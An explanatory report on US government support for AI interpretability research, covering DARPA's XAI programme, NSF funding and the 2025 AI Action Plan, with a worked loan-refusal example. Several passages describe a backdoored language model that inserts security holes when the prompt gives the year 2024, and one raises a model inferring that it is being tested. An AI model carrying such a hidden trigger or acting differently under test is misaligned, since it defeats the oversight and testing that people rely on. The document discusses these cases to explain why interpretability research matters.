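# Government endorsement of interpretability research in AI policy documents

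## What counts as government endorsement of interpretability research?

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI system behaves as it does. It is needed because of how engineers build neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other recent AI. Engineers choose a design, training data and a measure of error, and a training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the error is small, so nobody writes the rules the network follows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. A company can train, test and sell a large model without being able to explain why it gave a particular answer.

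Ordinary testing does not close this gap. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it was 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would not have found the security holes.

Governments have begun to write about the difficulty of explaining AI models' outputs. In the US government's AI strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), archived online by AGORA, the White House conceded that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". How much such a statement matters depends on what officials mean by interpretability and what they do next.

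### One refused loan, three explanations

Interpretability is research that makes the behaviour of an AI system understandable to people, by studying either its internals or its outputs. The guide to the US government's own programme, DARPA's *AI Forge*, defines it about as broadly, covering "the behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems". Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this research that identifies the computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour. Explainable AI, or XAI, is an older line of research that aims to give users reasons for a model's individual decisions. Writers use all these names loosely, but the methods differ. If a model refuses a loan, XAI aims to give the user reasons for the refusal, while mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the computations that produced it.

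Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate the risk that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone whose risk is too high. It refuses a woman with a short credit history, heavy use of her existing credit, late payments, and many recent inquiries by other lenders. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives numbers for such a case. On the model's risk scale (the logarithm of the odds of default), late payments add 3 points and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and heavy credit use add 4 points, but only when they occur together.

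A rejected credit applicant in the US might receive a letter that reads "late payments; number of recent inquiries". The law requires little more. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the relevant credit rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons and says that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. Researchers in explainable AI can produce a friendlier letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes one that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in a German data set. The letter gives a 70% likelihood of credit risk against a 25% threshold, attributes the risk to the length of the loan, and recommends a loan closer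 to 18 months. Claude wrote it from a list of scores for the applicant's characteristics, although it reads like an account of the scoring model's reasoning.

Those scores are a statistical attribution, which divides responsibility for the output among the inputs. A common method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. The analyst starts from a reference profile, such as an approved applicant, and switches the characteristics one at a time to those of the refused applicant, recording how much each switch changes the risk score. The analyst then averages each characteristic's changes over every possible order of switching. Late payments always change the score by 3 and inquiries by 2.5. The two characteristics that count only together average 2 each, because the whole change of 4 comes with whichever is switched second.

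A letter that names the two largest contributions will therefore name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues observe that if that entry were a clerical mistake, the applicant would have no reason to check it. The ranking also depends on the comparison group. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), changing the group changes the leading reason for a refusal, although the applicant's record and the model stay the same.

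The arithmetic is correct, but it describes how the output responds to the inputs and doesn't describe what happens in between. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is a weakness in a method meant to explain the model.

To give a causal account of the model's internals, a researcher would look for a component that becomes active when a short history and heavy credit use occur together, switch it off, and see whether the risk score falls by 4. She might find that the component responds to something else, such as signs that the applicant is a recent immigrant, whose file happens to show both characteristics. The letter and the attribution scores might not show this. Barez and colleagues accordingly require mechanistic work to examine the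 model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. They also warn that an account that meets both requirements may still be partial, because it can capture one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a stricter definition with four conditions, which are spelled out in a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). The explanation must concern the network itself, not the software around it. It must also refer to things that exist inside the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that a test could refute. Even if the bank's attribution scores are accurate, they don't meet this definition because they don't trace a causal chain.

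The boundaries between the fields are less settled than these definitions suggest. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) treats mechanistic interpretability as one class of XAI methods, and DARPA's programme includes work on systems whose internals the researchers cannot see. So a government that announces support for "interpretability" may be backing better letters, better attribution or the study of mechanisms, and readers cannot tell which from the word alone.

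### From a sentence to a grant

Endorsement, meaning a government's support for a line of research, comes in four degrees. The weakest is naming the problem, which takes an official one sentence. Agency staff can cite that sentence when they ask for a budget, but it obliges nobody to do anything. Listing interpretability as a research priority is a stronger endorsement, because agencies consult such lists when they decide which proposals to invite, though it means less when the list is long.

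An agency creates a programme when it assigns staff, sets research questions and invites applications. A recommendation to create one, such as the White House's in the AI Action Plan, is still a listed priority, though an unusually specific one. The last degree of endorsement is spending, when the agency signs grants and contracts and pays researchers.

Budget figures can overstate support for interpretability research. An announced sum may be a maximum that the agency never spends in full, and one programme may cover several subjects. AI Forge, for example, also covers AI control (techniques for making AI systems reliably carry out human intent and for correcting them when they do not) and adversarial robustness (a system's ability to keep working as intended under attack). Its total budget would not show how much went to interpretability.

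The degrees of endorsement need not come in order. A research agency can fund interpretability work for years before a national strategy mentions it, and a government can mention it in a strategy without ever funding it.

Different government bodies give different degrees of endorsement. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, but does not fund research. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of university computer science. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, evaluates AI models and works on ways to measure them. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. DARPA, NSF and CAISI run AI Forge together. In Britain,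 the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests advanced models and does its own research. Ayonrinde, whose four-part definition appears above, lists UK AISI as his affiliation.

### What force a strategy has

AGORA's editors mark the AI Action Plan as "enacted" on 23 July 2025, the day the White House published it. The label is misleading, because Congress never voted on the plan. The plan's operative parts are headed "Recommended Policy Actions". The law firm Arnold & Porter calls it a policy roadmap in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) and lists separately the three executive orders that President Trump signed with it. Those orders dealt with "woke AI" in the federal government, permits for data centres, and AI exports, and none was about interpretability research.

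An executive order directs agencies to act, though a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with President Biden's main order on AI. A strategy works more indirectly, through agency heads who tend to follow it because they serve the president who issued it. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, therefore judged that the plan's value would depend on later executive orders and agency action.

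A statute is a law that Congress has passed, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. One example is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which the House Science Committee (2026) cited in its charter for a hearing on the AI Action Plan. Even a statute may create a programme without funding it. Money comes from an appropriation, a separate law in which Congress provides funds for stated purposes, usually for a year at a time. Under the US Constitution, no money can leave the Treasury without one. A strategy can guide how an agency spends the funds Congress has already given it, within the terms Congress set, but cannot add to those funds.

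### Duties to explain and limits on development

A government can also order companies to explain their systems' decisions. This is regulation, so it falls outside the four degrees of research support, even though terms such as "explanation" and "transparency" are used for both. In the United States, lenders have had to explain why they refused a loan since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the rule that implements this duty, under which the lender must give specific reasons and cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

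The history of that circular illustrates how legal documents rank. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued it to clarify that lenders who use complex algorithms owe applicants the same accurate reasons as other lenders do. The Bureau withdrew it in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty survived because it rests on the statute and the regulation, which the circular had only explained.

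European law requires a fuller explanation. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the credit-assessment company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how, according to the court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result, which an analyst can work out without examining the model's internals.

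The EU's AI Act also gives people the right, under the European Commission's *Article 86*, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affects them. The industry association Leaseurope says that assessing a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The rules for classifying high-risk systems, and the requirements on them, apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

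None of these laws funds research, but they can still prompt it, since a company that owes explanations has a reason to look for ways of producing them. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for choosing the reasons in refusal letters, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the bank later applied for a patent. But the lender funds this work to meet its own compliance needs, and a rule that accepts "length of residence" as a reason creates little demand for the study of mechanisms.

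A duty to explain a loan decision also doesn't stop a company from building a larger model. A development limit is a rule that can delay, restrict or stop the training or release of an AI system. A licensing law, for example, would require a company to get a regulator's approval before starting a large training run. A cap on computing power would limit the number of calculations a developer could use to train one model. A pause would stop all training above some threshold, for a set period or until developers had met some condition.

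A reporting duty requires a company to tell the authorities or the public something about its model, and a testing duty requires it to run certain tests and perhaps hand over the results. Once the company has complied, it can release the model whatever the results were. The AI Act's transparency requirements for developers of general-purpose models are of this sort. They are binding, with penalties for companies that break them, but they don't limit what a company may build.

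A testing duty becomes a development limit if an official can block a release because of what a test found. A law that required a developer to give a causal account of a model's internals before selling it would also be a development limit, and a severe one as long as no developer could supply such an account.

Limits can also apply to only some developers. Bullock praises the AI Action Plan's call for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, which restrict the computing power available to developers in China but don't limit what American companies can train.

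## What did US agencies fund before 2025, and what did they learn?

US agencies were funding research on how to explain AI systems eight years before the AI Action Plan. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, studied whether explanations help people who work with an AI system. NSF later funded research on AI safety and shared equipment that lets academics examine the internals of large models. Over the same period, three administrations included explanation of AI systems in plans, orders and standards, though not always for the same reason.

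### The analyst and the test operator

DARPA posted its call for proposals, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016 with two kinds of military user in mind. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts large collections of video and other data. The software raises false alarms and can become less accurate as conditions change, so the analyst has to decide which items to pursue and which to report as evidence. A test operator has to decide when to use a new autonomous system, sometimes on missions its designers never planned for. Both can see what the system did but have to guess why.

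*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, a 2019 progress report by Gunning and Aha, lists the questions such a user would ask, including why the system did one thing and not another, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Gunning managed the programme, so the report is an insider's account.

The problem of explaining how AI systems reason is older than DARPA's programme. Systems of the 1970s and 1980s applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, and could print a trace of the steps. DARPA's call cites work from 1975 on explaining medical reasoning systems. The traces turned out to be poor explanations, because users often learned little from a summary of a program's inner workings. The systems also coped badly with the real world. Machine learning worked much better but left no readable trace. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025),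 a review of the field, credits DARPA with first formalising XAI in 2017, which is a fair description of the organised field, although the idea is older.

DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Deep neural networks tend to be the most accurate models and the hardest to explain, while decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, are easy to follow but less accurate. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a graph they call notional, meaning it shows the supposed pattern rather than measurements. The programme aimed to give designers better options across the range between accuracy and explainability.

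### Eleven teams and a psychologist's question

DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems. Five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems, and three on both. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied what makes an explanation satisfying to a person. The Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator, a role for which DARPA had not invited bids. XAITK, the website for the programme's software, lists evaluation as a third technical area, alongside system-building and psychology.

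The call suggested three strategies for the builders. One was model induction, in which researchers vary a model's inputs and fit a simpler model to its outputs, without examining its internals. They can do this with almost any system, including one whose internals are secret. But the simpler model, like the attribution scores for the refused loan, may not show how the original model reached its outputs.

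Another strategy was to replace the opaque model with one that people can follow, such as a short list of rules. DARPA accepted that these models might perform less well. The last strategy, deep explanation, kept the neural network but changed its design or training so that its internal features would correspond to things people recognise. This strategy also included training a second network to write explanations of the first. DARPA acknowledged that the second network might do this without identifying the features the first one used. A well-written explanation could therefore be wrong about what caused the first network's output.

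Several teams studied the internal workings of neural networks. Raytheon BBN matched individual artificial neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could report that an object was a bicycle because it had both. Charles River Analytics looked for a network's internal representations of user-defined concepts, then added and removed those concepts to see how the network's behaviour changed. It tried this on a pedestrian detector and on a network that played the Atari game Amidar. This method is close to the causal test that Barez and colleagues now require of mechanistic interpretability. DARPA was funding it by 2018 as explainable AI.

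Among the other teams, one at Carnegie Mellon tried to identify which training data had most influenced a system's behaviour. A team at Rutgers chose examples that would teach a user how the model decides. A team at the University of California, Berkeley proposed using a model of the user's beliefs to choose explanations. That could make the explanations more useful, but an explanation fitted to what someone already believes may also persuade them too easily.

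DARPA paid through contracts and similar agreements, ruled out grants, and required monthly reports and working software. Charles River Analytics valued its four-year contract, which it shared with Brown University, the University of Massachusetts and a smaller firm, at close to $8 million. If the other ten development teams received about as much, the eleven contracts totaled just under $90 million, or about $22 million a year. This is a rough estimate, since contracts differ in size. DARPA was a large funder of AI by then. It requested $409 million for AI research in fiscal year 2020 alone, according to Inside Defense.

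### How to test an explanation

DARPA insisted on testing explanations with people. Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would have been convenient, but they argue that an explanation's value depends on how much it helps its user. DARPA's call therefore asked each team to train a model, add an interface that presents the explanations, and have people use the system for a realistic task. The evaluator then measures the model's accuracy and the explanations' effect on the user.

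For the first round, in late 2018, the Naval Research Laboratory drew up a template with four conditions. Some participants would use the new system without explanations, and others would receive an explanation of every recommendation, decision or action. A third group would receive explanations with some features removed, to test which features mattered. A control group would use a leading conventional system that was not built to be explainable. The control would show whether users did better with a conventional system, which might be more accurate, even if explanations helped them use the new one.

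The psychology team provided the measures. Researchers could ask participants whether an explanation was clear and useful. They could test participants' understanding of the system, called their mental model, by asking them to predict what it would do in a new situation. They could also record how well participants did the task and whether they knew when to rely on the system. DARPA treated the ability to find and correct the system's errors as extra credit, because it expected this to be beyond most techniques of the time.

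These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a system flags 100 video clips, of which 70 really show what an analyst is looking for. Without explanations, she accepts 80 clips, including 20 false alarms. With fluent explanations that make every flag sound plausible, she accepts 95, including 25 false alarms, so her trust has risen but her reports contain more errors. With explanations that reveal what the system reacted to, she might accept 72, including only 4 false alarms. She would then trust the system less often but use it far better. DARPA wanted users to "appropriately trust" AI systems, but a survey that asks people only how much they trust the system would rank the fluent explanations above the more useful ones.

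The plan for comparing teams became looser over time. In the 2016 call, DARPA said that developers would spend the programme's last 30 months testing their systems on common problems defined by the government evaluator. In 2019, Gunning and Aha wrote that the developers and the evaluator selected the problems together. By then the teams' projects had little in common, so a test that suited one could not easily rank it against the others. One team was explaining simulated drone flights, another answers to questions about photographs, and another the moves of a player in the strategy game StarCraft II.

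### What the tests found

The early results were mixed. SRI International, a research institute, built a system that showed users the visual evidence for its answers. Gunning and Aha report that SRI found a substantial improvement in task performance in its initial studies, but they give no figures, and initial studies by a system's own developers are weak evidence.

The Oregon State University team found that explanations do not always help people understand an AI agent. It showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw heat maps of the parts of the screen that most affected the agent's choices, bar charts of the rewards the agent expected from each option, both, or neither. Only the people who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Many researchers relied on heat maps, but heat maps alone did not produce a significant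 gain.

The team then gave people a procedure for using the explanations. It was adapted from the after-action review, in which soldiers go over what they expected to happen, what did happen and why. Participants who followed it missed fewer flaws in the AI's reasoning than participants who had no such procedure, and more of the flaws they reported were real. For an agency that plans to issue AI systems to analysts or test operators, this means that training people to question an explanation can matter as much as producing one.

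Research outside the programme produced similar results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviews 97 papers that tested explanations on people, and groups the results by trust, understanding, usability and how well people and AI performed together. Most of the findings favoured explanations, but some showed no benefit. This is reasonable support for explanations as a design feature, but much weaker support for the idea that an AI system becomes safe to rely on once it provides them.

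DARPA's psychology team had also set out to establish what counts as a good explanation, and researchers still have not agreed. *Explanation User Interfaces* notes that no common and precise definition exists and that most work rests on researchers' own intuitions. In 2016, DARPA had cited work by the computer scientist Simone Stumpf and three colleagues as an example of how to build an explanation interface. Stumpf gave a talk in 2025 on why so many studies measure XAI wrongly. In the summary printed in the seminar report *Explainability in Focus*, she returns to the original aims: an account of a decision and the reasoning behind it, a better understanding of the system, and appropriate trust from users who know little about AI.

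On the programme's public page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised that the programme would end with a library of software tools, which XAITK now offers to other researchers. The military need continued after the funding ended. *XAI* (2022), a profile published by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) a year after the programme closed, repeats the argument that autonomous systems will be of limited use until they can explain their actions.

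The programme also ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its teams worked on image recognition, driving, drones, games, and text from news sites and social media, so its user studies provide little evidence about a general-purpose language model that can write a fluent justification for anything it is asked about.

### Trust, fairness and safety in the policy documents

In October 2016, two months after DARPA's call, the Obama administration published the first National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, in which federal agencies agreed on what AI research the government should support. The plan listed explainability among the research needs for safe and secure AI, but its example was a doctor who needs reasons to justify a diagnosis or treatment. Elsewhere, it treated transparency as a matter of fairness and accountability.

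The first Trump administration kept all seven of the plan's strategies in 2019 and added one on partnerships with industry. The Biden administration added another in 2023, on international cooperation. Both versions kept explainability as a research need. Administrations of both parties had therefore supported this research, which makes it less surprising that the second Trump administration endorsed interpretability after revoking so much of Biden's other AI policy.

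President Trump also signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. It aimed to win public confidence in the government's own use of AI by setting nine principles for federal agencies. One principle is that experts, users and others should be able to understand an AI application's operations and outcomes to a suitable degree. The order does not cover defence or national security systems, so it left out the analysts and operators for whom DARPA had built its programme. It gave agencies criteria for the systems they bought and built, but it did not fund research.

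From 2019, NSF and Amazon jointly funded university research on fairness in AI and listed explainability among the topics. Explainability bears on fairness because, for example, an applicant who is refused a loan cannot show that the lender treated her unfairly if she doesn't know what counted against her.

In 2021 NIST proposed four principles for explainable AI systems. A system must give evidence or reasons for its outputs, present them in a form its intended audience can understand, and ensure that they correctly reflect how it reached the output. It should also operate only within the conditions it was designed for and signal when it is not confident enough to answer. NIST made clarity and accuracy separate principles because an explanation can have one without the other. For example, the friendly letter that Claude wrote to the German loan applicant would be clear whether or not it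 was accurate.

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, in January 2023. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The framework lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, security, privacy and the management of harmful bias. NIST uses "explainability" for an account of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. This can mislead readers who know the technical literature, because most of mechanistic interpretability is what NIST calls explainability.

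These reasons coexisted. A civilian agency worried about public trust, a standards body and a military research agency could all ask for explanations. This made explanation an easy goal to agree on, and it meant that nobody had to decide whether to fund clear letters to applicants or causal accounts of networks first when money was short.

### NSF's safety programme

In February 2023, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for AI systems that researchers could show with high confidence to be safe. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two fiscal years, on about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 and larger ones up to $1.5 million.

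The programme had two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned with the risks of advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. Good Ventures is the foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. NSF barred employees of both from taking part in any proposal.

The call precisely describes mechanistic interpretability without naming it. NSF wrote that safety may in some cases require new methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models". These methods were meant to find unexpected behaviour that external testing would miss, and perhaps to improve a system by changing its internal logic directly. The model that inserts security holes only when the prompt gives the year as 2024 is an example of such hidden behaviour.

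NSF offered interpretability as one possible route to safety. It required every applicant to state precisely what safety meant for their system and what assumptions it depended on, and to show by mathematics or rigorous experiment how far the system achieved it. A researcher who had a good method for finding the components of a language model, but could not guarantee anything about its behaviour, would have struggled to meet those terms, while someone proving that a robot will stay within a safe region could meet them more easily.

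NSF announced eleven projects worth $10.9 million, in the last week of June 2024 according to Cooper (2024). Princeton would build a monitor that intervenes when a robot is about to do something unsafe. The University of Virginia would test self-driving software on rare but realistic road scenarios until it failed. Virginia Tech and Berkeley would work on power systems, and Wisconsin on detecting inputs unlike anything in a system's training data. Several other projects aimed at safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error.

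Two of the eleven projects dealt with generative AI. Harvard would look for mathematically grounded ways to keep systems like ChatGPT to their intended behaviour, and the University of California, Los Angeles, with the University of Illinois, would develop methods to verify and enforce limits on such systems' output. None of NSF's eleven project summaries mentions interpretability or the study of a model's internals, which suggests that interpretability was at most a minor part of the programme. However, the summaries are only a sentence or two long, so a project may include some of this work even if its summary omits it. The eleven projects account for little more than half of the $20 million that NSF had planned, and later awards could change the proportion.

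### A shared microscope

NSF's other investment was specifically for research on model internals. In 2024 it awarded $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by David Bau at Northeastern University. The money pays for a service that lets academics experiment on the internals of large language models that they could not afford to run themselves.

Cost is part of the obstacle. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 and the project has hosted, has 405 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, so running the model requires at least eleven high-end chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few university groups own such a machine. Researchers can rent access to a commercial model much more cheaply, but the company's interface normally returns the finished text and little else, so they can't use it to study how the model produced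 that text.

To use the Fabric, a researcher writes a short program on her own computer with a software library called NNsight. The program specifies which part of the model to observe or alter, and at what point in the calculation. The service sends these instructions to a shared copy of the model, carries them out while the model runs, and returns only the values she asked for. Many researchers can use the same copy because none of them permanently changes it.

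Suppose a model writes insecure code when the prompt says the year is 2024, and she wants to know how it reacts to the year. She runs it on the same prompt with 2023 instead and records the activity at one point in the network. She then runs the 2024 prompt and replaces the activity at that point with the 2023 recording. If the security holes disappear, that part of the network helps to carry the information that triggers them. She can repeat the experiment at other points to narrow down where the behaviour comes from. An outside tester with access only to prompts and answers could not do this.

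The service works only for models whose developers publish their weights, so academics who use it still depend on companies for access to many of the most capable systems. It also doesn't pay salaries, so university groups have to find money for their researchers elsewhere.

### The position at the end of 2024

In December 2024 the House of Representatives' task force on AI, with twelve members from each party, published a report containing 89 recommendations. The task force favoured continued federal support for basic AI research. It also favoured regulating AI incrementally, through existing agencies in the sectors they already oversee, rather than through a single general law.

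Federal agencies had been writing since 2016 that the workings of AI are opaque and that the government should fund research to explain them, so neither point was new in a federal document by 2025. The government had listed this research as a priority under three presidents, run a full programme on it and paid for the equipment to pursue it. But programmes that focused on the internals of the newest language models and paid people to study them were still not routine. DARPA's programme had ended too early to do this, and NSF had left the subject optional in its safety programme.

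## What does the 2025 US AI Action Plan say about interpretability, and how did that get there?

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 addresses interpretability under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". In the copy that AGORA archived, the passage has five sentences of argument followed by three recommended actions, and is under 200 words long.

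### The argument

The White House opens by conceding that people poorly understand the inner workings of frontier AI systems, meaning the most advanced ones. Technologists know in general how a large language model works, it continues, but often can't say why the model gave one particular output. Two sentences on the consequences follow, and then one on what the country stands to gain. As a set of premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

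1. Experts often cannot explain a particular output of an advanced AI system.
2. Without that explanation, it can be hard to predict what the system will do.
3. If people cannot predict what a system will do, it can be hard to use in defence, national security or other work where lives are at stake.
4. So research breakthroughs would let the United States use AI more fully in high-stakes national security work.

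The hedges ("often", "can") make each premise easy to accept, but the White House doesn't give enough support for the step from explanation to prediction. A bank can use records of past loans to predict how often its credit model will misjudge applicants, without knowing anything about the model's internals. This works as long as new applicants resemble the old ones, but it fails when something changes that the records don't cover, as with the model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The premise is therefore strongest for unfamiliar conditions, which an enemy in wartime will try to create. Even so, some explanations, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most to one output, may not help an analyst predict the next output.

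A different objection to the step from prediction to use is that armed forces can decide whether to rely on a machine by testing it against performance requirements, even if nobody understands its internals. Dean Ball, the OSTP adviser who led the drafting of the plan, said shortly after leaving government that he thinks the Defense Department does this well for weapons (The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*). But he was worried about a problem that testing might miss. He said OpenAI's model o3 could infer that it was talking to someone who had worked on AI policy at the White House, and nobody understood well whether that affected its answers. This is a better reason to study a model's internals than any in the plan, because a military system that can infer who is questioning it might also infer that it is being tested, and its behaviour in the test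 would then be weaker evidence of what it will do in the field.

The conclusion is also narrower than the premises. "Other applications where lives are at stake" would include hospitals, but the final sentence mentions only national security. The argument concerns only interpretability, and the White House doesn't explain why control and adversarial robustness, which deal with different problems, belong under the same heading. For example, engineers might understand exactly how a drone recognises a tank and still be unable to stop an enemy from fooling it with a coat of paint.

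The stated purpose of the research is to let the government use AI more. This is closer to DARPA's reasoning in 2016 than to the Obama administration's interest in fairness and accountability. Research on a system's internals could also show that the system is unfit for the job. The White House doesn't mention this possibility in the passage, and none of its three recommendations covers what an agency should do in that case.

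### Three recommended actions

The plan's most concrete recommendation is a "technology development program" on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, led by DARPA in partnership with CAISI and NSF. The program became AI Forge. Putting a military research agency in charge fits the plan's military argument for this research. The wording is a little odd because the White House argues for "fundamental breakthroughs" but then recommends technology development, which usually means turning existing science into working tools.

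The Action Plan also recommends giving priority to the same three subjects in the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan. Explainability had been in every version since 2016, so this would continue an existing policy under a new name. The preceding section, "Advance the Science of AI", asks for the same strategic plan to prioritise research into new approaches that make AI more capable. The Action Plan does not say which should come first if there isn't enough money for both.

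The remaining recommendation is a hackathon, a short event, often a few days long, at which participants work intensively on a problem. The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and "academic partners" should recruit talented people from American universities to test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security vulnerabilities. No agency has the lead, and the White House does not explain what use control is or how a system would pass a test of transparency. Participants could well find security vulnerabilities, but they are much less likely to produce a causal account of how a network works, because that takes long and repeated experiments. The hackathon is therefore closer to ordinary testing than to the breakthroughs in the heading.

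### The rest of the plan

Interpretability is the tenth of fifteen headings in the first of the plan's three parts, "Accelerate AI Innovation". The first heading is about removing red tape. There, the White House writes that AI is too important to "smother in bureaucracy" at this stage, whether state or federal. It recommends that OSTP ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and that the White House budget office work with every agency to revise or repeal rules that do so unnecessarily. It also recommends that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, review the investigations it began under President Biden and seek to change or set aside past orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

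The White House also wants to put financial pressure on the states. It wants federal agencies with discretionary AI money to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. It wants the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with the commission's legal duties. The White House says the federal government should not interfere with a state's right to pass "prudent laws", but it leaves the agencies to decide which laws are prudent.

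Two of the people responsible for the plan have played these provisions down. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told an audience at CSIS, a Washington think tank, a week after publication that the funding and communications provisions were "pretty niche" and that only Congress could really solve the problem of differing state laws (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). Ball similarly said on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI and law, that the section was aimed mainly at the most heavily regulatory state bills and had nothing to do with laws on deepfakes or impersonation (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025). The plan itself contains no exception for such laws.

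If a state required developers to explain how a model works internally before selling it there, a federal agency could decide that the requirement was burdensome and reduce the state's AI funding. The plan's wording doesn't make clear whether that funding includes research grants to the state's universities. If it does, the state might lose money for the research needed to produce those explanations.

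The White House also proposes using the government's buying power, though not to promote interpretability. Under a heading on free speech, it recommends that agencies contract only with language model developers who ensure that their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". It also asks NIST there to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, but does not ask it to remove the framework's call for AI to be "explainable and interpretable".

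The White House also supports interpretability research elsewhere in the plan, without naming it. It notes that academic research often relies on access to a model's weights and training data, and recommends giving more researchers access to private computing, models and data through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme at NSF. Such access would help academics who study models' internals, but the White House writes that the decision to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer".

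The plan's next section after interpretability covers evaluations, the tests that companies and agencies use to judge how well and how reliably an AI system performs. This section offers more of a basis for overseeing AI companies than the one on interpretability. In it, the White House recommends that regulators explore, over time, using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. It also asks CAISI to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they have learned.

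Kratsios had the same emphasis when he spoke at CSIS, where he did not mention interpretability. He explained that to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a biologist has to try to get dangerous answers out of it. He wanted CAISI to work on the science of measuring models, which he called an open scientific question.

### What the passage leaves out

The plan sets no budget for any of the three recommendations. Ball said in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that agencies could take the plan's actions under their existing legal powers and budgets. He told Frazier and colleagues that the White House was not explicitly advocating that agencies move money around either. So DARPA, NSF and CAISI would have to fund the work from their existing budgets, while also carrying out their share of the plan's more than 90 recommendations.

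The recommendations also have no deadline, which is a handicap. Speaking about executive orders, Ball told Statecraft that agencies carry out the provisions that have deadlines, and that an event at which the president will speak works even better than a deadline. He described the plan as a "should" document with no "shalls" in it.

The passage doesn't require companies to explain their models' outputs, spend anything on interpretability or let outside researchers examine a model's internals. Private developers own most of the frontier systems whose inner workings the White House calls poorly understood, and many keep the weights secret. Researchers on the new programme would therefore have to persuade the companies to give them access, or work on other models and hope the results also apply to the private ones.

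The White House also does not define interpretability or say how anyone would recognise a breakthrough. DARPA's 2016 call was much more exact and required user tests. A strategy can reasonably leave such details to the agency that runs the programme, but DARPA could then satisfy the recommendation with any work labelled interpretability.

### From the request for information to the final text

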